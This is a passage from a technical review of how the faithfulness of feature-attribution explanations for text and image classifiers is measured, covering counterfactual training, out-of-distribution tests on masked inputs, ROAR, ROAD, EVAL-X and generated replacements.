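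The seed could still affect whether training converged. When trained with masks, the larger RoBERTa failed to converge in up to three of five runs on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, two sets of artificial stories with questions. The averages over all 16 data sets exclude these runs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected better training settings to solve the problem, since they had used standard settings not designed for artificial data.

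### A statistical test of the network's internal values

To check texts that were only partly masked, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar adapted a test from computer vision called MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher. It compares the numbers inside the network with those that the network produces for a set of reference texts. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the validation texts, masked in the same way as the training texts. Each layer represents every token by a list of numbers. For each place in the list, keep the highest value found anywhere in the text.
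2. Do the same for a test text. For each value, find the share of validation texts with a lower value and the share without one. The smaller share is the p-value, so an unusually high or unusually low number gets a small one.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. It sorts the *N* p-values, multiplies the *i*-th smallest by *N*/*i*, and keeps the lowest result.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values, and compare the total with those of the validation texts. This gives one p-value for the text.
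5. Combine the p-values of all the test texts by Simes's method. If the result is below 0.05, at least some of the texts count as OOD.

The combining steps are meant to prevent false alarms. A layer of the smaller RoBERTa has 768 numbers per token, and a few will look extreme by chance. Suppose one has a p-value of 0.005 and the rest are unremarkable. Simes's method multiplies 0.005 by 768, which gives 3.84, so the one extreme number is not evidence that the text is unusual. If 100 numbers had p-values of 0.005, the result would be 0.005 × 768/100, or about 0.04.

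Madsen, Reddy and Chandar added to the experiment with random gaps by running the test separately for each explanation method, masking the tokens that the method ranked highest. The test usually found signs of OOD inputs after ordinary fine-tuning, but consistently found none after masked fine-tuning, apart from a few data sets at full masking.

BoolQ was the exception, since the test did not clearly reject masked texts for the ordinary models either. The researchers suspected that BoolQ's training set of 7,542 examples was too small for the model to forget what it knew about MASK. That fits the idea of gradual forgetting, but size can't be the whole explanation, because MRPC, a paraphrase data set with only 2,934 training examples, followed the general pattern. The researchers also do not list RTE, which is smaller still, as an exception.

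The contrast between the two kinds of training is also less informative than it looks, because MaSF takes its reference texts from validation data treated like the training data. The references are therefore masked texts for a model trained with masks, and should be complete texts for an ordinary model. A masked text is bound to look more usual among other masked texts, whatever the model has learned from them. Testing an ordinary model against masked references would show how much of the contrast comes from training. The results for masked fine-tuning do suggest, more narrowly, that the network responds to texts masked according to an explanation much as it does to texts masked at random.

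At full masking, the test and the accuracy results disagreed. On a few data sets, such as bAbI-2, MaSF classified completely masked texts as OOD even after masked fine-tuning, although accuracy had reached the majority baseline. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar blamed the test, because its reference data contain very few completely masked texts. The calculation supports them on that point. If the masking rate *r* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance that all *n* tokens of a text are masked is

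$$\int_0^1 r^n\,dr = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For a text of 100 tokens this is about 1 per cent, so the 2,000 validation texts of bAbI-2 would include about twenty completely masked references.

But the training data have the same shortage. Half of the 8,000 bAbI-2 training texts are masked in each pass, so at that length only about forty would be completely blank. A blank text is therefore rare in the training distribution, and the test may be correct in classifying it as unusual. The accuracy result shows that the model still gives it a sensible label, so an input can be statistically unfamiliar and still get a sensible response.

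A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that an input is familiar. The test assumes the input is familiar and looks for evidence against this, so a weak test will find none even when the input is unfamiliar. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar make this point and recommend checking with several methods. MaSF examines each number separately and keeps only its highest value in the text, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, which may matter for masked text.

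The test also does not take predictions into account. Because MaSF compares each model only with itself, a masked text could be entirely typical for each of two models with different seeds and still get opposite labels from them.

### Agreement between seeds

Neither group compared models trained with different seeds, either in their responses to fragments or in their explanations. Hase and colleagues left the remaining influence of the seed and the prior to future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether explanations agree more across seeds after masked training than before it. The central claim for counterfactual training, that it makes explanations depend less on the seed, therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence.

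The 2021 results are weak evidence that the seed influences CT models less. Hase and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their average scores by resampling both the test texts and the ten seeds, so a smaller influence of the seed should make the intervals narrower. For the Comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations, the intervals were narrower for CT models on all six data sets. On MultiRC, for example, the margin fell from 4.84 to 2.18 points. But the scores were lower too, and as a share of the average score, the margin shrank on only three data sets. For Sufficiency, the margins also shrank on only three. The intervals also depend on the choice of texts, and two models can have the same average score while highlighting different words.

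Other ways of making models less dependent on the seed have had some success. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that the seed affected explanations based on attention, gradients and LIME. They averaged each model's weights over the course of training, which cut the standard deviation of performance between seeds by an average of 72 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how much the explanations varied.

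Swamy's thesis on student success, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, tests whether adversarial training makes explanations vary less with the random initial weights. In adversarial training, the model learns from inputs altered slightly in the direction most likely to mislead it. The results were promising for explanations that describe what would have to change for a student to get a different prediction, and Swamy then tried the approach with LIME and SHAP. This is the closest work to the missing experiment, but slightly altering a student's data is very different from removing most of the words from a text.

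The noise test that Zheng and colleagues used also does not show whether models trained with different seeds rely on the same words, because a metric could rank the noisy explanations correctly for every seed even if the models relied on different words.

A direct comparison would also have to account for randomness in the explanation method. *SAM* (2020) reports that heatmaps from an explanation method varied less across its search seeds for image classifiers trained to be robust than for ordinary ones. The classifier stayed the same in each comparison, so the training seed did not cause the variation. If counterfactual training similarly made explanations from LIME or a search method vary less with the method's seed, explanations of different models would agree more even if the models differed as much as before.

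*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the effects of the model's seed and the explainer's seed by varying each while holding the other fixed. Changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement between explanations on two smaller tabular data sets, while changing the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones. Researchers who change both seeds at once could therefore mistake an improvement that came mainly from less noise in the explainer for an effect of counterfactual training.

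The training seed controls several sources of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends controlling the initial weights, the order of the data and any random regularisation separately, and comparing the models' outputs as well as their explanations. In counterfactual training (CT), the seed also determines which words are removed from each training copy. With about ten such copies of each text, two CT models see largely different fragments, and this alone could make them disagree about some of the fragments that an explanation method later selects.

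## Comparisons of explanation scores between models

Counterfactual training made models more accurate on masked text, but explanations of those models usually score worse on Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the training made models harder to explain, because they think standard models owe their good scores to the way they respond to inputs they never trained on. The results could also mean that counterfactually trained models draw on more of the words in a text, so removing a few words affects them less.

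### Standard and CT models on six data sets

For each of six data sets, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten standard and ten CT versions of BERT and explained predictions on 500 test texts. They used the attention mask as the Replace function throughout. They limited most methods to about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, so none of these could score higher just by using more compute. In the four data sets that pair a document with a question or claim, they removed words only from the document.

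With random search, the simplest of the search methods, the average scores in points were:

| Data set | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, CT | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, CT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
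| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |

CT models had worse Comprehensiveness on all six data sets, by between 3 and 24 points. The Sufficiency results are less clear. CT models did much worse on SNLI, but the difference was less than five points on every other data set. On BoolQ, CT models had better Sufficiency with all eight methods in the main comparison, not only with random search.

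On short SST-2 texts, even the best possible explanations score worse for CT models than for standard models. Hase and colleagues used the 500 shortest test sentences, which are short enough to try every permitted selection of words. The best possible Sufficiency was −0.91 for standard models and 2.68 for CT models, and the best possible Comprehensiveness was 56.29 and 49.26, respectively. Random search had come within 0.3 points of all four figures, so it had not missed much better explanations of the CT models.

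Nobody can try every selection for a document of several hundred words, but results from a stronger search suggest that weak search does not cause the gap between standard and CT models. On BoolQ, Parallel Local Search raised Comprehensiveness by 17 points for standard models and 16 for CT models, so the gap stayed at about 25 points. On FEVER, the gap was 13.6 points with either search method. If weak search were the cause, a better search should have narrowed the gap.

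The choice of explanation method can nevertheless reverse the result. With Integrated Gradients, CT models had 4 to 12 points better Sufficiency on all five data sets for which Hase and colleagues report it. A researcher who used only that method and metric would have concluded that counterfactual training makes models easier to explain.

### Extreme confidence on fragments

Hase and colleagues attribute the worse scores of CT models to the range of responses a search can exploit. They argue that a search can more easily find fragments that push the model's confidence close to 1 or 0 when the altered inputs are OOD.

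If so, a standard model's confidence should vary more from one fragment to another. Their supplement allows a rough check because it includes scores for vanilla gradients, which did badly enough to stand in for a poor explanation. On BoolQ, standard models had a Sufficiency of 30.81 with vanilla gradients and −1.17 with Parallel Local Search, a difference of 32 points. For CT models the scores were 16.40 and −3.52, a difference of 20. The difference was smaller for CT models on all six data sets, by 4 to 12 points. CT models lose less confidence when an explanation keeps the wrong words, which also accounts for the odd result with Integrated Gradients, at least on the longer documents.

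Earlier work had found networks that were far too confident on fragments of their inputs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. A network that answered questions about short passages gave the right answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with confidence 0.78. It gave the same answer with confidence 0.91 when only "did" was left of the question. Questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and the second sentences of SNLI pairs to 1.5.

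People, by contrast, scored only 31.72 on the reading questions when they saw just the remnants, down from 80.58, and they preferred these remnants about as often as random ones of the same length. Feng and colleagues attributed the networks' behavior to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach a network to lower its confidence when a question makes no sense. Their networks were older than BERT, but BERT-type classifiers do something similar, as later examples in this section show.

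Still, a remnant that means nothing to people may carry information about the label. Feng and colleagues mention that SNLI's second sentences contain accidental clues, enough to train a classifier that never sees the first sentence. They also fed 150 of their SNLI remnants to a network with a different architecture and different initial weights, which made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing among three labels would match about a third of the time. Since the networks differed in both respects, their agreement most likely comes from the training data. This is some evidence against the idea that the prior and the seed dominate predictions on OOD inputs, although the networks could agree on the label and still differ greatly in confidence.

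Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to be as uncertain as possible on such remnants, while still predicting correctly on complete inputs. Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, but the remnants grew. For the reading questions they went from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and the question about Tesla was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with confidence 0.52. Judged by Sufficiency, the network had become harder to explain, since it needed more words to keep its prediction. Yet the new remnants made more sense to people, who answered better from them. For the reading questions, people preferred them to random ones of equal length 63 per cent of the time, up from 54.

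Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs brought no such improvement. Counterfactual training also removes words at random, so it may not bring one either. But it trains the model to predict the original label, whereas Feng and colleagues apparently used their randomly shortened inputs, like their other shortened inputs, to train the model to be uncertain.

### Reliance on more words

One would also expect a narrower range of confidence from a model that spreads its reliance over many words. Likewise, in the two sums from Edin and colleagues, the model with most of its weight on one feature has the wider range of possible scores.

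Counterfactual training encourages a network to rely on more words. When copies of a review keep only a tenth of its words, "brilliant" is missing from about nine in ten of them, so a model that depends on that word alone can lower its loss by learning to use "moving" and "gripping" as well. If the finished model also uses all three words on complete reviews, masking "brilliant" changes its prediction little, and a low Comprehensiveness score correctly reflects that the other words still support the prediction.

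Edin and colleagues use two more toy models to work out the effect of such redundancy. Both take four features, each present or absent, and output 1 when all four are present. In the first model, either feature of a pair is enough, while the second requires both.

| Model | Best possible Comprehensiveness | Best possible Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 × (*a* or *b*) + 0.3 × (*c* or *d*) | 0.600 | 0.325 |
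| 0.7 × (*a* and *b*) + 0.3 × (*c* and *d*) | 0.925 | 0.650 |

In the "or" model, removing *a* has no effect while *b* remains. The best order of removal for Comprehensiveness therefore produces drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.6. Redundancy makes Comprehensiveness worse and Sufficiency better, because a single feature from each pair restores the full output. A model that needs its features in combination has better Comprehensiveness and worse Sufficiency.

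The scores on real data partly fit this. On BoolQ, CT models had much worse Comprehensiveness and slightly better Sufficiency, as if counterfactual training had moved them towards the "or" model. On SNLI, Comprehensiveness barely changed and Sufficiency became much worse, which resembles a move towards the "and" model. Such a move is plausible because whether one sentence contradicts another depends on words from both. The smallest Sufficiency test keeps about two words of an average SNLI pair, and a model that is nearly certain from two words is probably relying on the accidental clues or overconfident. On SST-2, both scores became worse, as they would if the models had just spread their reliance over more words.

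But an account that can fit every pattern after the fact explains little. Lower confidence on complete texts would also fit the BoolQ scores, because both metrics subtract the model's confidence on a fragment from its confidence on the complete text. If confidence on complete texts falls by two points while confidence on fragments stays the same, Sufficiency improves by two points and Comprehensiveness worsens by two. A drop of that size could produce the whole change in Sufficiency on BoolQ, but only a small part of the 24-point change in Comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues do not report average confidence on complete texts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

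A CT model can detect where the gaps are, so it might use spare evidence on texts with gaps and still depend on one word in a complete review. Removal tests can't show this, but gradients can be calculated on the complete text alone and would show whether CT models spread importance over more words than standard models do. Edin and colleagues recommend using entropy to measure how concentrated importance is, and keeping it separate from the faithfulness score. Nobody seems to have measured this concentration for CT models.

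### Whether CT models are harder to explain

"Harder to explain" could mean that even the best explanation scores worse, or that explanation methods fall further short of the best one. Comparing raw scores supports only the first meaning. SST-2 again provides the clearest evidence on the second, because its best possible scores are known. Relative to those scores, LIME explains standard and CT models about equally well. It reached 93 per cent of the maximum Comprehensiveness for both, scoring 52.42 out of 56.29 for standard models and 45.75 out of 49.26 for CT models. On Sufficiency, it missed the best possible score by 2.9 points for standard models and 3.2 for CT models.

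On the other five data sets, the Parallel Local Search score can serve as an estimate of the maximum. On four of them, LIME's Comprehensiveness reached a larger share of this estimate for CT models than for standard ones. On BoolQ, the shares were 76 per cent for CT models and 71 per cent for standard ones. The exception was SNLI, with 87 per cent for CT models and 93 per cent for standard ones. The estimate is imperfect, since LIME exceeded it for CT models on MultiRC, but these results show no general sign that LIME performs worse on CT models.

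Other models do show real differences of the second kind. Edin and colleagues rescaled Comprehensiveness by each model's limits and compared a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on the same film reviews, on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. The best explanation method scored 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. They suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that the explanation methods assume it does not. So it can make sense to call one model harder to explain than another, but not on the evidence of raw scores.

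Hase and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer standard models because they are "more easily explained". This conclusion is more convincing than their explanation of the gap. If standard models score well because they are overconfident on fragments, their scores are no reason to prefer them. If CT models score badly because they use more words, the gap reflects how widely a model spreads its reliance, not how accurately anyone can describe it. Some people may want a model whose decisions rest on a few words, but they would need evidence that standard models behave that way on complete texts. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, go further. Their definition of faithfulness requires that the model was trained on, or regularised for, the kind of altered input that the explanation uses. A standard BERT classifier fine-tuned on complete texts would fail that condition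 whatever its score.

The margins of error do little to clarify these comparisons. With random search, as with LIME, CT models had narrower margins than standard models on Comprehensiveness for all six data sets. Their margins on Sufficiency were wider for five of the six, but standard models often scored so close to the best attainable Sufficiency that their scores could vary little between seeds.

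### BERT and RoBERTa with equal accuracy

Two models can also differ widely in their scores when neither has had special training. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from a public benchmark on four data sets. They ranked the tokens of each text by Integrated Gradients and, like Zafar and colleagues, masked them in that order until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens they had to mask. A text whose class never changes counts as 100 per cent masked, the worst possible result.

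Each table cell gives the figure for BERT first, then the one for RoBERTa. F1 measures accuracy, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones.

| Data set | F1 | Fidelity | Texts that never changed class, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0, 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0, 86.0 |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0, 94.0 |
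| Tweets on climate change | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5, 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the models are equally good at the task, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. This is because RoBERTa kept its prediction on 86 per cent of the comments however many words were missing, while BERT did so on only 9 per cent (last column).

Since the unchanged comments add nothing to the average, RoBERTa's fidelity on the rest must have been about 84, which means that the class changed after 16 per cent of the tokens. BERT's was about 33, so its class changed only after 67 per cent. Roughly 91 per cent of the comments in the data set are harmless. The figures would fit if RoBERTa classified heavily masked comments as harmless and BERT classified them as toxic. RoBERTa's label would then never change on a harmless comment, but would change from toxic to harmless as soon as the offensive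 word was gone. BERT would label every harmless comment toxic once little of it was left. Crothers and colleagues give no breakdown by class, so this is a guess, but it would be a real-life case of two models with opposite responses to masks and the same accuracy on ordinary text. On Civil Comments, BERT's figures look like RoBERTa's, so such a response would not be a fixed trait of BERT.

A model can therefore score low while behaving sensibly. Crothers and colleagues point out that removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic, and that a classifier whose prediction stays the same is resisting a crude attack. They reject Yoo and Qi's (2021) suggestion, based on such scores, that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

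One example shows how a good explanation can get the worst possible score. A classifier rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a film review, as positive with 99.1 per cent confidence. Integrated Gradients picked out "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", which seems reasonable. With all three masked, confidence fell to 71.7 per cent. It then rose as more words were masked, reaching 94.8 per cent with only "words" left. The predicted class never changed, so the explanation got no credit for finding the words that mattered most.

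To find out why masked texts cause these problems, Crothers and colleagues averaged the numbers in the second-to-last layer of each network to get one vector per text. As they masked more tokens, these vectors moved away from those of the complete texts and became more alike. On SST-2, where the sampled texts averaged 12 tokens, masking just two tokens produced a clearly separate cluster. On the Wikipedia comments, the vectors moved less in RoBERTa than in BERT, which may be why RoBERTa changed its predictions less often.

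This confirms that the networks represent masked texts differently, as any network that uses its input should when half the words are missing, but it does not show that their predictions on those texts are arbitrary. Crothers and colleagues also did not vary the seed, and they rely on Zafar and colleagues for evidence of its influence. Their better evidence is that the scores could change greatly when the training changed. They retrained each classifier with added adversarial texts, in which an attacker had changed a few words or letters to cause an error. RoBERTa's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the type of attack, but on SST-2 it changed by less than four points. They advise against using such scores to compare the interpretability of models.

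### One model on texts from another domain

The scores can mislead even when the model stays the same and only the texts change. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned BERT on one kind of review and explained its predictions on complete, natural reviews of other kinds. They expected explanations to be less faithful on these unfamiliar reviews. They measured faithfulness with versions of Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness that run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

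In many cases, explanation scores rose when a model was tested outside its training domain. A model trained on Yelp reviews had an F1 of 96.9 on Yelp and 86.8 on film-review sentences, but the Sufficiency of its best explanations rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Random explanations, which assign importance without using the model, improved even more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the best method's lead over them fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting a random baseline next to every score, and trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats that baseline.

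Subtracting the baseline doesn't always remove the rise. A model trained on film-review sentences had a Comprehensiveness of 0.39 on such sentences and 0.54 on full-length film reviews, and its lead over random explanations grew from 0.20 to 0.31. Its explanations may have been better on the full-length reviews. But those reviews are much longer, so the same percentage of tokens covers many more words, and the two scores come from different tests.

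### Rankings of explanations for a single model

Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency have performed better when comparing explanations within one model. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) paired explanations from established methods with random ones for the same prediction and checked which scored better on each metric. It used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and data set. For BERT, the non-random explanation scored better in 77 per cent of pairs on Comprehensiveness and 74 per cent on Sufficiency, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For a simpler network, the figures were 76 and 75 per cent.

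As far as Chan and colleagues describe them, none of these models had trained on texts with missing words, so unfamiliar inputs evidently do not ruin comparisons within a model. A score of 100 was probably out of reach, because the established methods included simple gradients, which sometimes do little better than chance. However, the test is easy, since telling LIME from random numbers is easier than telling it from a slightly better method. The test also favours explanations that come from removing words, because the metrics are themselves based on the effects of removing words.

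Metrics that depend on when the predicted class changes did worse. The one closest to the fidelity score of Crothers and colleagues ranked the real explanation higher in 68 per cent of pairs for BERT and 64 per cent for the simpler network. Chan and colleagues give the reason that if a model assigns an empty text to the same class as the original, the class may never change, however good the explanation is. This reason fits the Wikipedia comments.

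Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness can also disagree about a single model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that for some models and inputs, the two metrics rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Redundancy is enough to cause this. For example, suppose a model outputs 0.7 if *a* or *b* is present, plus 0.3 if *c* is present, and the input contains all three. Keeping only *a* preserves 0.7 of the output and keeping only *c* preserves 0.3, so Sufficiency ranks *a* higher. Removing *a* changes nothing because *b* is still present, but removing *c* lowers the output by 0.3, so Comprehensiveness ranks *c* higher. This disagreement doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs, and more training wouldn't settle which ranking is right.

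Counterfactual training (CT) left most of the method rankings unchanged. On BoolQ, the eight methods ranked in the same order by Sufficiency for standard and CT models, except that two nearly tied search methods swapped places. The rankings were less stable on SNLI, where Anchors scored 8 points higher than LIME on standard models but 4 points lower on CT models.

Recent work on larger language models scores explanations against chance. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often these preserved more of the prediction than each of 50 random selections of the same size. Each comparison uses a single model, so a model that is generally more confident on fragments gains no advantage. The explanations did worse than chance in 18 of 56 combinations of model,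 data set and method when the researchers deleted the remaining tokens.

Which model looks easier to explain still depends on the Replace function, which determines what takes the place of the missing words. On a version of SNLI, attention-based explanations beat the random selections 86.4 per cent of the time for Llama 3.2 and 77.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 under deletion. When Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with words from other texts, Llama's figure fell to 42.6 per cent, while Qwen's barely changed, at 77.5. The ranking of methods for Llama also changed. Attention did slightly better than gradients under deletion, but with the gaps filled, gradients beat the random selections 83.4 per cent of the time, about twice as often as attention.

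Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test for comparing models. They divide an image into patches, delete one patch at a time, and check whether the patches that an explanation rates highest are also those whose deletion lowers the model's output most. The test uses only the order of the drops, not their size. They first fine-tune each model on images, half of which have a random patch missing, so that it is trained on the kind of image used in the test. For ResNet-50, this raised accuracy from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent on images missing the patches whose deletion was most damaging, and slightly raised accuracy on complete images. They found that models designed to be explainable scored higher than standard ones. The test deals with unfamiliar inputs and differences in confidence, but not with redundancy. If two patches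 each show enough of a dog to identify it, deleting either one alone hardly changes the output, and both will rank as unimportant.

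## Other corrections: retraining, separate evaluators and output calibration

Counterfactual training has to happen before deployment, and it changes the model that people use. Other researchers have left the classifier alone and instead trained new networks for the test, made the altered inputs look more natural, or adjusted the classifier's outputs. With some of these corrections, the score no longer comes from the network that researchers wanted to explain.

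### Removing features and retraining

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) judges an explanation method by the accuracy of new networks. Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and used the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour and trained five networks from scratch on each altered data set. The method scores better if the accuracy of these networks falls more steeply.

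On three image data sets, vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that drops negative signals) did no better than a random ranking. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the importance scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, clearly beat the random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks in the test are not the network that produced the explanations. They argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But if accuracy doesn't drop, the explanation may still be faithful. For example, if a network recognises dogs by their heads alone, a faithful explanation marks the head. A new network trained on images with the heads removed can learn to use the legs instead, so accuracy hardly falls and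 the faithful explanation scores badly. Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal partly for this reason, since a sudden drop would show the level at which the last redundant evidence was removed.

ROAR therefore mainly measures how much the remaining pixels reveal about the label, which is a property of the data. Its results varied little between new networks trained on the same images. This doesn't show that the explanations are stable, because the pixel rankings for each data set came from a single stored network, and a network trained with another seed might have produced different rankings.

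### Labels that leak through the gaps

The new networks can also learn the label from the shape of the gaps, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR replaces it with a flat patch on the same side. The new network can infer the side from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR scores the explanation poorly.

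Let *C* be the class, *M* the pattern of removed pixels and *x*′ the altered image. Mutual information, written *I*, is the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Rong and colleagues used the identity

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

ROAR's accuracy reflects the left-hand side, but the test should measure only $I(x';C\mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values. The pattern leaks an additional $I(M;C)$. The last term would offset that leak if the pattern were hard to reconstruct from the altured image. With a fixed filler colour, a network can reconstruct the pattern almost perfectly, so the last term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the leak.

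To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the patterns without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the patterns from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients were enough for almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for complete photographs. Random rankings leave no such pattern, which may partly explain why they did so well in ROAR.

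Their remedy is a less conspicuous filler. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those directly adjacent and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. They then ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Interpolated pixels |
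| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important or least important pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important or least important pixels removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the filler was better, so ROAD (Remove and Debias) omits it. ROAD scores the original network and takes about 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time. The agreement between rankings with and without retraining is encouraging, but both versions use the same filler and could share its faults.

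ROAD also has no direct equivalent for text. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that it relies on neighbouring pixels in an image tending to be alike. In text, averaging the words on either side of a gap does not produce a word. Both tests remain in use for images. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10 and ROAD results on ImageNet.

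Features with negative scores also leak information. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so it removes these features last, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can be highly informative. For example, a patch of fur might add a little to a network's score for "dog" and more to its score for "wolf". This lowers the probability of "dog", so the patch gets a negative score for that class, but a new network can still learn to recognise dogs from it. When Cai and colleagues removed the 90 per cent of features with the largest absolute scores, accuracy was 6 per cent lower than after random removal, so Integrated Gradients did beat chance. Hooker and colleagues had seen a small gain of the same kind when they squared the scores, which also removes the sign.

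Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. The other layers are unchanged, so the result is more closely tied to the original network than a ROAR score is.

### A separate evaluator

Jethani and colleagues had already noticed that the new networks trained for ROAR could learn a code hidden in the explanations. Their alternative, EVAL-X, is the separate model that exposed the one-pixel code for handwritten digits. It is trained on inputs with random gaps, so it can't learn such a code.

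They also used EVAL-X on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Given the regions that L2X had selected, L2X's own classifier labelled 75.0 per cent of the images correctly and EVAL-X 54.0 per cent, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and almost always preferred those of REAL-X, the same researchers' method, which trains its classifier on inputs with random gaps. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are better evidence that the selections are plausible than that they are faithful.

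EVAL-X can also reveal when an explanation leaves something out. In one artificial data set, the sign of one feature determined which of the others affected the label. The INVASE method selected that feature in only 41 per cent of cases, because its classifier could infer the sign from which other features were present. The chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.803 with INVASE's classifier and 0.740 when EVAL-X replaced it.

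The score comes entirely from the evaluator. If ten classifiers differ only in their seed, one evaluator can score the explanations of all ten, and the classifiers' responses to gaps, whether odd or sensible, no longer affect the result directly. EVAL-X measures whether the selected features predict the correct label, not whether the classifier relied on them. The evaluator also has its own seed and prior.

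Random masking does not prevent every way of encoding the label either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes two simple ones that get optimal EVAL-X scores. The selected words can themselves reveal the label. For example, a selector that has already classified a review as negative could pick whichever word the evaluator most strongly associates with negative reviews, even if the classifier had ignored it.

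### Generated replacements

Another approach keeps the original model and fills the gaps with plausible content. The marginalise function does this for BERT, at a high cost in computing time and with poor accuracy in the 2021 tests. For language models that predict the next token, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second model, an editor, to rewrite the text. The test works as follows:

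1. An explanation method picks the 10 per cent of tokens that mattered most to the model's label.
2. The editor receives the text with those tokens masked, together with the model's second choice of label, and fills the gaps to fit that label.
3. If the model's prediction doesn't change, the share of masked tokens rises by 10 points, up to 50 per cent.

A method does better if the editor needs to rewrite fewer tokens. The model under test was Gemma-2b, a small language model, in one version fine-tuned on the task and another trained to follow general instructions. To check familiarity, they counted a text as OOD if the model found it more surprising than 99 per cent of the original sentences. These are the shares of OOD texts on SST-2, with the range across three explanation methods and, for the edited texts, three editors:

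| Replacement | Fine-tuned model, per cent | Instruction-trained model, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from the editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Tokens deleted | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Attention set to zero | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| MASK token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

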